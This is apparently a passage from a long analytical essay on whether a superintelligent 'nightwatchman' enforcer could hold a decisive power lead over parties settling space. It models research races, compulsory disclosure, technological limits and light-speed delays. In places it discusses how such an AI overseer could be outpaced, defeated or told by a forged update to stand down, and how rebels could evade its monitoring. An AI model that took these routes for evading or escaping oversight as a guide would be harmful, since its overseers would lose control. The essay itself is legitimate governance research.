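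An enforcer with more resources could also do more research. Suppose, as an illustration, that effective strength is resources multiplied by technology, that everyone devotes the same share of resources to research, and that technology is proportional to the cube root of research. The enforcer's research advantage of 2.5 to 1 over a single party then gives it a technology advantage of about 1.4 to 1 and a total lead of about 3.4 to 1. A tenfold lead over any one party would take a levy of about 36 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when technology is equal. A tenfold lead over all ten parties, if they shared their research and fought together, would take about 85 per cent.

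The enforcer might do better than this, because it has nothing else to spend its income on. A party that wants to fill its galaxies with happy minds may put only a twentieth of its resources into research. If the enforcer spent half its income on research, a 20 per cent levy would give it 25 times the research effort of any one party and 2.5 times that of all ten combined. But with an exponent of one third, 25 times the research yields only about 2.9 times the technology. A party planning to defect could also greatly increase its research spending, although the enforcer might treat that as a warning.

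In the earlier example of two parties, war destroys a fifth of everything, which puts a rough limit of 20 per cent on the levy. A levy that high would take everything the parties gained by avoiding war, and any higher levy would leave at least one of them better off fighting.

This is too pessimistic if the alternative to an enforcer is an endless arms race rather than one short war, because an enforcer would then save the parties what they had been spending on their own defences. It is also too pessimistic if war would destroy much more than a fifth of what the parties were fighting over. A war between civilizations with advanced weapons could plausibly destroy most of it, and the parties might then accept a levy of 36 per cent. But parties that expected a short war with fairly little damage would not.

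### Copying the parties' strategies

Perhaps an enforcer could keep its share of power by copying the most successful parties. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has called a general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. So the second player can't have one. In Christiano's version, whatever one group does to gain influence, a group with different values can do as well. The two need to differ only in how they eventually use that influence.

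If this is right, an enforcer with a fifth of all resources should be able to keep about a fifth of all influence by investing and expanding where the parties do. But copying them would only preserve the ratios the levy created, including the enforcer's 1-to-4 disadvantage against all ten parties combined.

In the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption could fail. His main example is a group he compares to locusts, whose members value growth and consumption for their own sake. When they reach a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to get to the next one slightly faster. A group that wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't copy this strategy without giving up what it wanted. It couldn't negotiate a slower race either, because the locusts like racing.

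Several of the other failures apply directly to an enforcer:

- Some groups will lie, cheat and steal, while others have rules against it. An enforcer that must not attack before a breach can't copy a party's surprise attack.
- Some groups have to protect something fragile. Carlsmith's example is biological humans, and an enforcer has to protect every party's territory while an attacker can choose a single target.
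- Groups that care less about whether their successors share their values can save the cost of making sure. An enforcer has to pay that cost, because an upgrade that changed its goals would defeat its purpose.
- Reckless groups may gain an advantage by acting before they have thought things through. A comment under the talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which anyone who stopped to reflect would fall behind.

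Carlsmith also mentions that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, and that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that some groups would refuse to cause. Both points matter less for an enforcer with narrow goals. It doesn't need converts if the levy is secure, and whether it would object to cruelty depends on its mandate.

A goal-limited enforcer would also have some advantages. It has no wilderness to preserve and no population to keep happy, so it could burn a galaxy it owned for speed if its mandate required that. This makes it more like the locusts than most parties are. It is unclear whether these advantages would make up for having to protect everyone and wait for others to move first. If any of the parties are like locusts, though, the enforcer probably needs a lead over them from the start, because it can't count on keeping up by imitation.

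Imitation also requires the enforcer to know what the parties are doing. Every move in Hex is visible, but a party could develop a new weapon in secret and use it before the enforcer could copy it.

### Compulsory disclosure

The settlement could require every party to tell the enforcer everything it discovers. Jones's theory starts from the fact that an idea, unlike a factory, can be used by any number of people at once. A party that disclosed a discovery could still use it fully and would lose only the advantage of being the only one to know.

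If disclosure were complete and immediate, the enforcer would always know at least as much as any party, whatever the value of the exponent, and its own research would put it further ahead. The next table compares the enforcer's total lead with and without disclosure, using the same invented numbers as before: a 20 per cent levy, ten equal parties, and strength equal to resources multiplied by technology. The figures are long-run ratios and leave out the feedback from technology to research. When the enforcer faces one party, that party is assumed to know only its own discoveries.

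| Opponent | Disclosure to the enforcer | Lead at an exponent of one third | Lead at an exponent of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | No | 3.4 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 |
| One party | Yes | 5.8 to 1 | 59 to 1 |
| All ten, sharing research | No | 1 to 6.3 | 1 to 23 |
| All ten, sharing research | Yes | 1 to 3.7 | 1 to 3 |

Without disclosure, a higher exponent makes a large coalition far more dangerous, because the coalition does more research than the enforcer. Disclosure removes that danger, but it can't make up for the coalition's larger resources. The coalition would also presumably stop disclosing once it decided to rebel. The enforcer would keep what it had already learned and would know that something was wrong, but from then on it would be doing a fifth of the research.

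Delays in learning of discoveries also matter more when technology improves faster. If technology doubles every ten years, an enforcer that learns of each discovery a year late is only about 7 per cent behind because of the delay. If technology doubles every month, the same delay puts it about 4,000-fold behind. Forethought finds it plausible that AI systems and physical infrastructure could eventually double within weeks, though it doesn't claim that technology would improve at the same rate. Between star systems, the speed of light would impose delays of years even if every party were honest.

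Some parties would hide research, and a single hidden discovery could make a whole class of the enforcer's weapons useless. The enforcer would therefore need to inspect laboratories as well as read reports, and to understand what it found there. The simple model understates this risk because it treats technology as a smooth quantity. In that model, with an exponent of one third, a hidden laboratory that did 1 per cent of all research and could build on everything else that was known would put its owner only about 0.3 per cent ahead.

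Spying might not reveal what parties fail to disclose. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the important secrets, a human spy couldn't join a team of AI systems in a data centre, and stopping those systems from leaking would be much easier than silencing a whole industry. If this is right, both the enforcer and the parties could guard their discoveries very well, and a party that refused to disclose its work would be much harder to catch than a present-day company.

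Companies today struggle to keep their discoveries secret. Forethought says that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, a single published graph made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. These cases are weak evidence about an enforcer, because OpenAI was selling a product to the public and could not inspect its rivals' laboratories or stop their work. An enforcer could do both, and it would have no product to sell.

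The scenario *AI 2040* includes a policy of total research transparency for AI, which would give competitors access to each other's discoveries. The usual objection is that developers would have less reason to pay for research if everyone else got the results immediately. The effect could be small, because being first to use a discovery may still be valuable. Less research by the parties might even help an enforcer, which would then have less to keep up with.

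A more serious problem with disclosure to everyone is that it would hand each dangerous discovery to the party most likely to misuse it. If the discovery made existing AI systems much more capable, nobody could later withdraw it. Telling only the enforcer avoids this and preserves more of the incentive to do research. But it gathers every party's secrets in one place, so anyone who broke into the enforcer's records would learn them all. It also requires far more trust in the enforcer, since a party could no longer rely on any secret defence if the enforcer turned against it.

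American officials faced a version of this problem in 1946, while trying to prevent a nuclear arms race. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the State Department, argued that inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly building bombs. It proposed an international authority that would itself own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The authority would also do research, partly so that its staff would know enough to recognise new dangers. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He wanted the authority to stay at the forefront of atomic knowledge, because only the best-informed body could judge which activities were dangerous.

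But Baruch did not expect the authority to stay ahead in an open race. His plan gave it the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, while countries could continue less dangerous work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. His plan for keeping the authority ahead in knowledge therefore already included a technology cap.

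## Would the lead last once technology reaches its limits?

An enforcer would not have to out-research other civilizations forever if technological progress had an end. Nick Bostrom calls that end technological maturity. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, he defined it as having capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilization can still build more starships, but it can't design much better ones. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines life in such a civilization, where human labour is obsolete and human nature is "entirely malleable".

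Physics gives good reasons to expect a ceiling on technology. Nothing travels faster than light, a star gives off a limited amount of power, and no material can be stronger than the bonds between its atoms allow. Erasing one bit of information also releases a minimum amount of heat, called Landauer's limit, so a conventional computer can do only a limited amount of computation with each joule of energy.

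Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, estimates how much room is left:

- **Chips.** At Landauer's limit, one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. A simple operation on 8-bit numbers takes about ten, so a perfect chip could do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the limit in about 43 years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.
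- **Software.** A human brain does about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. The note assumes that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29, or 100,000 times as many. Brains are also far from perfect learners, and the note allows another factor of between 10^4 and 10^10 for better algorithms and better data. The total is between 10^9 and 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12.
- **Energy.** AI could use about 10^14 times as much energy as it did in 2025 if it captured everything the Sun emits.

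On these figures, better ideas could multiply AI's effective computing power about 10^18-fold, and more energy could multiply it another 10^14-fold. Once technology reaches its limits, every party has the ideas, so they can compete only for energy.

### What a ceiling does to the lead

Suppose again that effective strength is resources multiplied by technology, and that a party's technology has reached a fraction *s* of the ceiling. Further inventions can multiply the party's strength by at most 1/*s*. The enforcer can't rise above the ceiling either, so its technology can be at most 1/*s* times as good as the party's. The most a party could gain by surprise therefore equals the largest technical lead the enforcer could have, and both shrink to 1 as the party's technology approaches the ceiling.

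For example, an enforcer might have ten times as many resources as a party, with its technology at 99 per cent of the ceiling and the party's at 50 per cent. Its total lead is then about 20 to 1. Once the party reaches the ceiling, the lead falls to about 10 to 1, and no discovery can reduce it further. With the exponent *m* = 2 in the earlier contest formula, the enforcer's chance of winning 100 challenges in a row falls from about 78 to 37 per cent.

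The earlier example of a 20 per cent levy gives a more mixed result. With a research exponent of one third and no disclosure, the enforcer falls from 3.4 times the strength of any one party to 2.5 times at the ceiling, where only resources count. But the ten parties together also fall, from 6.3 times the enforcer's strength to four times. Reaching the ceiling makes a single party harder to police and a coalition easier, because the coalition no longer gains anything from doing more research than the enforcer.

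A mature coalition might be better organised, though. Hwang expected cheats to be worse than punishers at acting together, but parties that can redesign minds could presumably create loyal, cooperative soldiers.

### More of everything instead of better weapons

Among mature civilizations, the enforcer's lead would depend on resources, information and position. Position can matter even when both sides are equally skilled. In Hex, for example, the player who moves first always wins if both play perfectly.

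Once technology reaches its limits, a resource cap, which limits how much matter, energy or territory a party may control, could largely replace a technology cap. If no party may hold more than a tenth of what the enforcer holds, the enforcer can let them all invent whatever they like, because there is little left to invent. The same rule would guarantee almost nothing today. A party whose technology is a millionth as powerful as the limit allows might make itself a thousand times stronger with a few breakthroughs, which would easily outweigh a tenfold difference in resources.

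But once better technology can no longer make up for a smaller share of resources, the enforcer would need half of the total to keep a tenfold lead over any one of ten parties, unless it could count on the others' help.

The cap would also have to cover growth by means other than conquest, since two parties could merge, or one could buy another's galaxies, as people do in *AI 2040*. Saving energy could also narrow the lead, because a party that uses little energy for a billion years keeps fuel that the enforcer may have used on patrols. If the enforcer uses half its stock while the party saves everything, a tenfold lead becomes fivefold without anyone acquiring anything.

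Parties that expected all this would have a strong reason to use any temporary lead in technology to claim resources early. *How to make the future better* warns that even a single company might gain permanent material superiority in this way. A settlement that fixed the parties' shares beforehand would prevent this, but it would make the original division very hard to change. Britain grew powerful through the Industrial Revolution because there was so much left to invent, but a poor party at technological maturity would have no such opportunity. This strengthens the complaint in *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* about a permanent underclass, even one that is rich by today's standards.

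### Would maturity bring stability?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that reaching the limits of technology would help the lead last. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. New technology has often upset the existing order, and at those limits there would be no new technology. He expects change to slow down even earlier, as civilizations explore more of what is possible. Advanced AI would also help rulers predict events, so they would be less likely to lose power through a mistake.

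That leaves outsiders as a source of disruption. MacAskill thinks that either a single dominant power or conditions that strongly favour defenders could prevent this disruption, so technological maturity is only part of his explanation. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that the world's values might stabilise by default if maturity came with human immortality, cheap and reliable ways to give AI systems any goal, and AI systems that are equally capable whatever their goals. The last condition is doubtful if Carlsmith is right about locusts. *Deep Utopia* doesn't provide independent support because, as the economist Robin Hanson observes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the book assumes total peace and permanent control of AI from the start when it asks how to live.

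Still, there is good reason to expect fewer wars among mature civilizations. In Powell's model, a party attacks early because it expects its rival to grow stronger. Once technology reaches its limits, a rival can grow stronger only by gaining resources or a better position. These gains are probably easier to observe than inventions, and a settlement can regulate them.

The years before technological maturity look much more dangerous. MacAskill expects that if AI set off explosive technological growth, even a small lead could soon become decisive. If capability doubled every month, a party three months ahead would be eight times as capable as its rivals. At maturity the same three-month lead would give it no advantage, so the leader would have a brief opportunity and would know that it would not return.

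Powell's model shows how this could cause a war. Suppose A and B have equal resources and no enforcer, and A's technology is at 99 per cent of the ceiling while B's is at 50 per cent. With *m* = 2, A would win a war today about 80 per cent of the time. If war destroys a fifth of everything, A can expect about 0.64 per period from attacking. Once B has caught up, B could get 0.4 by fighting, so A could keep at most 0.6 in peace. A therefore does better by attacking now, even though it is in no danger of falling behind. An enforcer that expected its own lead to shrink would have a similar reason to restrict the parties while it still could.

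In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes further dangers on the way to technological maturity. New weapons might give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and there might be a level of technology at which a civilization almost certainly gets devastated. A world could reach that level long before maturity.

The enforcer does not need to start with a plan for the next billion years, however. MacAskill points out that a government secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. Seventeen such stages would take it past a million years. If each had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 84 per cent, and about half of the risk would come in the first 5,000 years. *AGI and Lock-in* is more optimistic about an institution that is already dominant and has unlimited loyal AI systems. It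 argues that, even before technology matures, no new technology would plausibly let a powerless faction overcome such an institution. That argument covers only powerless factions, and the parties to a settlement would have some power.

### Waiting before expanding

If the period before technological maturity is dangerous, the parties could stay in the Solar System until that period is nearly over. Forethought suggests this in its proposal for a nightwatchman, an enforcer with a copy in each settled star system. The delay would give people time to decide on the nightwatchman's rules and learn more about the dangers it must guard against. Sending probes first and enforcers later would be risky because the colonies might outrun or overpower the enforcers.

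The speed of light also makes an enforcer much easier to outrun once technology matures, because its ships can then be only slightly faster than a fleeing probe. If a party's probe leaves a year early at half the speed of light, an enforcer's ship travelling at 99 per cent of light speed catches it about a year after setting out. If the probe travels at 99 per cent and the ship at 99.9 per cent, the chase takes about 110 years.

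Waiting puts some galaxies permanently out of reach because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Galaxies are moving apart and, according to *From the Big Bang to the Multiverse* (2010), will evolve in isolation. Forethought doesn't estimate how much a delay would lose, but a rough calculation is possible. In standard cosmology, a ship leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are up to about 16.5 billion light-years away today. That distance shrinks by about one light-year for each year of delay, so the reachable volume falls by about one part in 5.5 billion a year, or one part in 5.5 million over a thousand years. A million-year delay would lose only about one reachable galaxy in 5,500.

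The danger of keeping everyone in one place may matter much more. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, a thousand-year wait would carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000, more than 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost. A well-prepared AI civilization could probably survive such disasters but might not survive a war, and waiting would keep all the parties within range of one another during the most dangerous period.

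Nobody knows how long it would take to reach technological maturity. The Independent, writing about *Deep Utopia*, says it could be years or millennia away. MacAskill thinks AI could help civilization develop many of the relevant technologies within years or decades. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls it plausible that automating AI research would rapidly produce AI far better than human experts, but less certain that such AI could then build science-fiction technologies within a couple of years, because that assumes a shortage of capable workers is the main limit on technological progress.

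A delay would also require agreement from everyone able to launch a probe. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rushed to settle space independently, agreeing to ban a powerful weapon or to hold a period of reflection could become far harder. Cheating would take little energy. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. A party with a thousandth of that output could save up an hour's worth in six weeks, and it might need only one successful probe to found a rival civilization. The ban on probes could be fairly narrow, since Forethought sees no threat in those that are very slow or can't copy themselves. But enforcing it would require a working enforcer in the Solar System before technological maturity, when the enforcer's lead would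 be least secure.

### Recognising the ceiling

The parties might not be able to tell when technology had reached its limits. Forethought estimates that software could improve by a factor of 10^9 to 10^15 in total, so a civilization that had improved its software a billionfold might be at the limit or a factor of a million below it. Some limit exists, because a computer of fixed size can run only a finite number of different programs. But there is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest one that does its job, and searching through all the alternatives would be hopeless.

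A long period without discoveries would be weak evidence that technology had reached its limits. Under a rule of thumb that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a civilization that has seen no breakthrough for a thousand years, and has no other evidence, should put the chance of one in the next thousand at about 50 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident that none would come in the next billion years, it would first have to go 99 billion years without one, about seven times the present age of the universe. A good theory of physics would justify more confidence, at least about limits on energy and speed, but would probably be much less informative about software, strategy or design.

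The economist Matt Clancy argues that new technologies are often combinations of older ones, so the number of possibilities is enormous, and people seem to explore them haphazardly. With 1,000 components, there are more than 10^23 ways to choose ten. Testing a billion combinations a second would take about eight million years, and choosing thirty components instead of ten would make the search practically endless. Clancy also argues that some inventions get an early lead by luck and then attract most of the later work. Two civilizations might therefore both stop finding anything new while using quite different technologies, and each could still have a weapon the other had never considered. He also gives the opposing view that most combinations may be useless, in which case everyone would end up with much the same inventions.

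Strategy may have the least definite limit. Perfect play exists in Hex, where both players see the whole board, but a war depends on hidden information and on guessing what an opponent will do. A plan that works against one enemy may fail against another that has studied it.

The enforcer doesn't have to be certain that it has reached the ceiling if its material lead is large enough to keep it ahead when another party discovers something it missed. If it has ten times a party's resources and the party makes a discovery that triples its strength, the enforcer still leads by about 3.3 to 1 and, with *m* = 2, would win about 92 per cent of the time. A discovery that multiplied the party's strength by ten would make them equal. The parties could therefore set the resource cap according to how large a discovery they thought they might have missed.

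Such a margin would not help against a weapon that made resources irrelevant. Forethought reports Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that someone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, even at technological maturity. If this is possible, a party with a tiny fraction of the enforcer's resources might be able to destroy everything, so the enforcer would have to be close enough to stop it beforehand.

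## Can the lead be held in every star system?

An enforcer with a single headquarters can't be close to every party. Light takes about 4.2 years to travel from the Sun to the nearest star, about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. If a party in Andromeda seized its neighbour's stars today, an enforcer in the Solar System would find out in about 2.5 million years, and its ships would then take at least as long to get there.

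Human governments have never had to work across such long delays. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The delay to Andromeda is ten million times as long.

Late punishment might still deter a patient party. If a rebel plans for five billion years and expects to lose everything after five million, it benefits for only a thousandth of that time. The bigger problem with the delay is that it gives the rebel five million years to fortify itself. Someone also has to send the fleet, and Forethought expects the nearby galaxies to strengthen their own defences instead.

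### Why a rebel might be hard to dislodge

Space may be defence-dominant, meaning that holding a territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. The main argument is that a distant attacker doesn't know where to aim. A laser gives no warning, because no signal can outrun its light, but nobody can steer the beam after firing it. As 80,000 Hours explains, an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict where the stars would be, but not habitats, fleets or computers that kept moving. A free-floating habitat that drifted at only one kilometre per second, in a direction the attacker couldn't guess, could by then be anywhere within about 17 light-years.

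Ships can correct their course, but their speed makes them vulnerable to collisions. Jordan Stone suggests surrounding star systems with debris to destroy anything approaching at close to the speed of light. At 99 per cent of that speed, hitting a one-gram pebble releases as much energy as about 130,000 tonnes of TNT. An invader that wants to keep what it conquers must also slow down and fight with only what it has brought, while the defender can draw on the output of whole stars. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* considers two evenly matched civilizations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, and still favours the defenders when there is enough energy around each star to power enormous arrays of lasers.

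*Colder Wars* is much more pessimistic, and claims that the threat of retaliation will not keep the peace in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. It starts from the novel *Ender's Game*, in which humans destroy an alien species rather than risk another invasion, and compares this with early Cold War proposals that the United States attack Russia before Russia had built many nuclear weapons. Powell's model also gives some parties a reason to strike first, but the strike has to work. It might work against a civilization on planets, whose orbits an attacker can calculate, and fail against one in moving habitats.

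In 2025 Stone thought attackers would win, because a self-replicating probe could study any defence and redesign itself to overcome it. By 2026 he expected fundamental physics to give defenders the advantage, though he thought the size of that advantage would be hard to determine. It probably also varies with distance. While a beam travelled between the Sun and the nearest star, the drifting habitat would move less than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Neighbouring stars may therefore be much less safe from each other than neighbouring galaxies.

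The lead an enforcer needs depends heavily on the size of the defender's advantage. In the earlier example, the defender's odds at equal strength were nine to one, and the enforcer needed a lead of 30 to invade. If those odds were a million to one, it would need a lead of about 10,000.

Strong defences would also leave the enforcer with less to do, because few parties would try to conquer anyone. But Forethought lists three harms that a single star system could still cause: a wasteful race for unclaimed resources, a weapon such as vacuum decay that reaches everyone, and enormous suffering that nobody outside could stop. The race or the weapon could wreck a division of the galaxies even if no party invaded another. An enforcer would have to prevent both, because it could not repair the damage afterwards.

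### Doubts about governing space at all

Some writers think nobody could keep order across such distances. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that space colonies would develop different values, and perhaps become different species, while having weapons that could destroy other colonies. Torres thought neither a common government nor mutual deterrence could keep the peace among them, so it would be better not to colonise space, or at least to delay it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similarly bleak conclusion in 2020. He also worried that a self-sustaining colony as near as Mars might drift away from Earth's values and out of its control.

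The planetary scientist Ian Crawford is more hopeful. He favours a federation, in which each world governs itself and a common authority handles only matters that affect them all. This might work within the Solar System, where messages take minutes or hours. Between stars, a federation would face the same delays as any other government. Crawford's division of powers would still be useful, but part of the federal authority would have to be in each star system from the start.

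### A copy on every probe

The nightwatchman is an attempt to hold the lead in every star system. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens, and does nothing else. The immediate source of the idea is a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. The supplement briefly suggests that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, which would stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others.

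The idea is older than the scenario. Forethought credits a forum comment by Avi Parrack, who imagined a very capable system whose builders could verify its restraint, and says others in the effective altruism community had been considering similar ideas for some time. Parrack was replying to an essay Stone published in 2025. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal for what to do with an aligned superintelligence, mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering something very similar in 2022 under almost the same name.

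Forethought's version, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the Solar System carries a copy of the nightwatchman.
2. The copy has a decisive strategic advantage in the new colony, a lead so large that nobody there could successfully resist it, and it keeps that advantage as the colony grows.
3. To keep its advantage, it may need to monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligent systems. Any such system must either be aligned with the nightwatchman or be unable to interfere with it. The copy, or a delegate it trusts, would probably also audit how the colony uses its computers.
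4. It lets no probe leave unless that probe carries another copy, and it stops launches that break the rules against wasteful racing.
5. It accepts changes to its code from legitimate authorities. If everyone votes for a new prohibition, every copy adopts it, and if someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, every copy learns to watch for it.

Copies of the nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant parties. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth spends resources on something that Andy in Andromeda values, and in return Andy runs digital copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps spending resources for about two million years before he finds out. With a nightwatchman at each end, the one in Andromeda would notice at once.

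This design addresses a weakness in the earlier argument that a dominant institution can stay dominant. That argument assumed the institution started out dominant. A nightwatchman could start out dominant, because on arrival the whole colony consists of what the probe brought. If the copy controls the first factories, nobody can build a rival without using equipment it already oversees.

It also makes large coalitions harder to form. Five rebellious parties facing a central enforcer could combine their forces. If each lives in a different star system with its own nightwatchman, each has to defeat that nightwatchman before it can help the others. Suppose each rebellion has a 1 per cent chance of success and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all five succeed is then one in ten billion. But a rebel that discovered how to defeat one copy could send the method to the other rebels,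 and the outcomes would no longer be independent.

The local copy of the nightwatchman would have to fight alone, because help from another star would take years to arrive. It therefore needs a sufficient lead of its own. Defence dominance wouldn't help it much, because a rebel in the same system is only minutes or hours away at the speed of light.

### Sending the nightwatchman later

If the settlers left before a nightwatchman was ready, it could take a long time to catch their ship, as calculated earlier for ships travelling at nearly the speed of light. Even if the nightwatchman reached the colony, it might be too weak to police the settlers.

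Suppose a colony starts with one probe's worth of equipment and doubles its industry every year. If a nightwatchman arrives ten years later with the same equipment, the colony will be about 1,000 times its size. If it arrives after twenty years, the ratio will be about a million. The nightwatchman could bring more equipment, but it would have to accelerate and then stop all of it, while the colony could build more from local materials.

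Stone is less worried about early, slow missions. A ship launched in the next few decades might take so long to arrive that a better one could easily catch it, and the first settlers probably wouldn't rush on to the next star. A later mission might then invite them to join a common system of government. He admits that they might refuse and might be able to defend their star system. According to Forethought, the nightwatchman must be ready before anyone launches a probe advanced enough to win a race for space or cause a disaster affecting everyone. Nobody yet knows how advanced such a probe would have to be.

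### The ageing copy

A nightwatchman that arrives on time may still fall behind. Suppose that it does no research and depends on updates from a centre *D* light-years away, while the local parties keep pace with the centre through their own discoveries. If strength doubles every *T* years, the parties gain on the copy by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*).

The table shows this factor for a few distances and rates of progress.

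| Distance from the centre | Strength doubles every 10 years | Every 1,000 years | Every million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 1.3 | 1.003 | practically 1 |
| 1,000 light-years | about 10^30 | 2 | 1.0007 |
| 100,000 light-years (across the Milky Way) | off any scale | about 10^30 | 1.07 |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | off any scale | off any scale | 5.7 |

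If strength doubles every ten years, a tenfold lead would shrink to about 7.5-fold at the nearest star, which might be tolerable. At 1,000 light-years, the copy would be obsolete. Reinforcements have a shorter range than updates because they can't set out until a call for help arrives. At the same rate of progress, a local rebel becomes ten times stronger in about 33 years. To arrive within that time, reinforcements must come from less than about 17 light-years away, and only a few dozen star systems are that close.

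The largest numbers in the table could never be reached, because technology would reach its limits first. On the earlier estimate, better ideas could multiply the effective computing power of AI about 10^18-fold, which would take only about 600 years at one doubling every ten years. An outdated copy is therefore in the greatest danger during the last centuries of rapid progress, while a copy built close to technological maturity would hardly become outdated. This is one of the better arguments for delaying expansion until technology is close to maturity.

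Before maturity, the local copy of the nightwatchman has to do its own research. Its location would help. A signal from Neptune reaches the Sun in about four hours, so if the parties had to disclose their discoveries, a copy in the same system would learn of each one within hours. It would still need to understand them and find countermeasures. A copy that never became more capable than it was at launch might read every report and still fail to recognize an important discovery.

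A discovery made in one star system need not give a party an advantage over the nightwatchman in the others. A party that governs a thousand systems might invent a weapon in one and send the design to the rest, but the design can't travel faster than light. If the local copy of the nightwatchman notices the discovery in time, its warning reaches every other system at the same time as the design. The party gains an advantage only if that copy misses the discovery or takes too long to understand it. A party that wanted to exploit this would do its secret research wherever the nightwatchman was weakest.

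Distance would hamper changes to the nightwatchman's rules far more. A proposal from a capital at the centre of the Milky Way would take about 50,000 years to reach the edge, the votes would take another 50,000 to come back, and the result would take 50,000 more to go out. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some settlements out of range of any new signal from home. If a ship or signal that leaves now can reach 16.5 billion light-years, the figure given earlier, a settlement in a galaxy 16 billion light-years away could receive only what its founders' home sends during roughly the next half a billion years.

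Forethought doesn't expect this to matter much for newly discovered dangers, because it thinks science will have found nearly all dangers before anyone leaves the Solar System. That seems reasonable if people wait for technological maturity, but optimistic otherwise. Isolation would also protect a settlement from distant rebels, and its nightwatchman would have to keep up only with nearby parties. But if the rules contained a mistake, nobody elsewhere could correct it.

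Updates are also a danger, because a party that forged one convincingly could tell every copy within reach to stand down. A warning sent after the forgery could never overtake it. A nightwatchman might therefore refuse any update that weakened its powers, but this would make it harder to repeal a bad rule.

### Ten billion chances to fail

Stone's 2025 essay argued that settling the galaxy could make humanity less safe. His list of possible disasters includes vacuum decay, self-replicating weapons and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Any one star system might be very unlikely to cause such a disaster. But if each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one of *N* systems does so within *t* centuries is

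1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*),

which approaches certainty as *N* and *t* grow.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a simple model in which settling more planets first lowers the risk to humanity and then raises it. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle the planets that failed, so humanity is lost only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys all the others. The risk to humanity per century is about 10 per cent with one planet, about 7 in a million with six, and about 63 per cent with a million. Ord stresses that the numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

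Ord thinks the risk depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than the number of people. Good government can make a system less dangerous than its most reckless citizen, but the galaxy may still be as dangerous as its most reckless system. With 100 billion systems, keeping the total risk to 1 per cent per century would mean keeping each system's risk to about one in ten trillion.

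The argument depends on the disasters being possible. Stone's estimate of the probability that at least some are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent. His critics think that an advanced civilization could defend itself against most of the listed disasters, including self-replicating weapons, and that the rest rely on doubtful physics. A process that physics allows may also be impossible to start. For example, a black hole of 10^100 kilograms is possible in theory, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. Stone also acknowledges that civilizations might agree that nobody should take such risks. Their choices would then no longer be independent.

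A nightwatchman would reduce the danger from each system, but the same arithmetic applies to nightwatchmen. Suppose there are ten billion settled systems and each system's copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever failing. The expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Forethought considers an even larger civilization, with billions of galaxies that each contain millions of star systems. At the same failure rate, the expected number of failures would be about a million.

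Forethought asks for "100% reliability", by which it means an expected number of failures well below one across all civilizations and all of the future. For an expected 0.01 failures among ten billion systems, each copy's lifetime chance of failure would have to be at most one in a trillion. If the copies served for a billion years, that would be about 1 in 10^19 per century.

Forethought suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software (software mathematically proven to meet its specification) might make such reliability possible. These methods work well against errors in hardware and code, but they help less when a party invents something the specification doesn't cover. That kind of failure matters most if the parties keep innovating.

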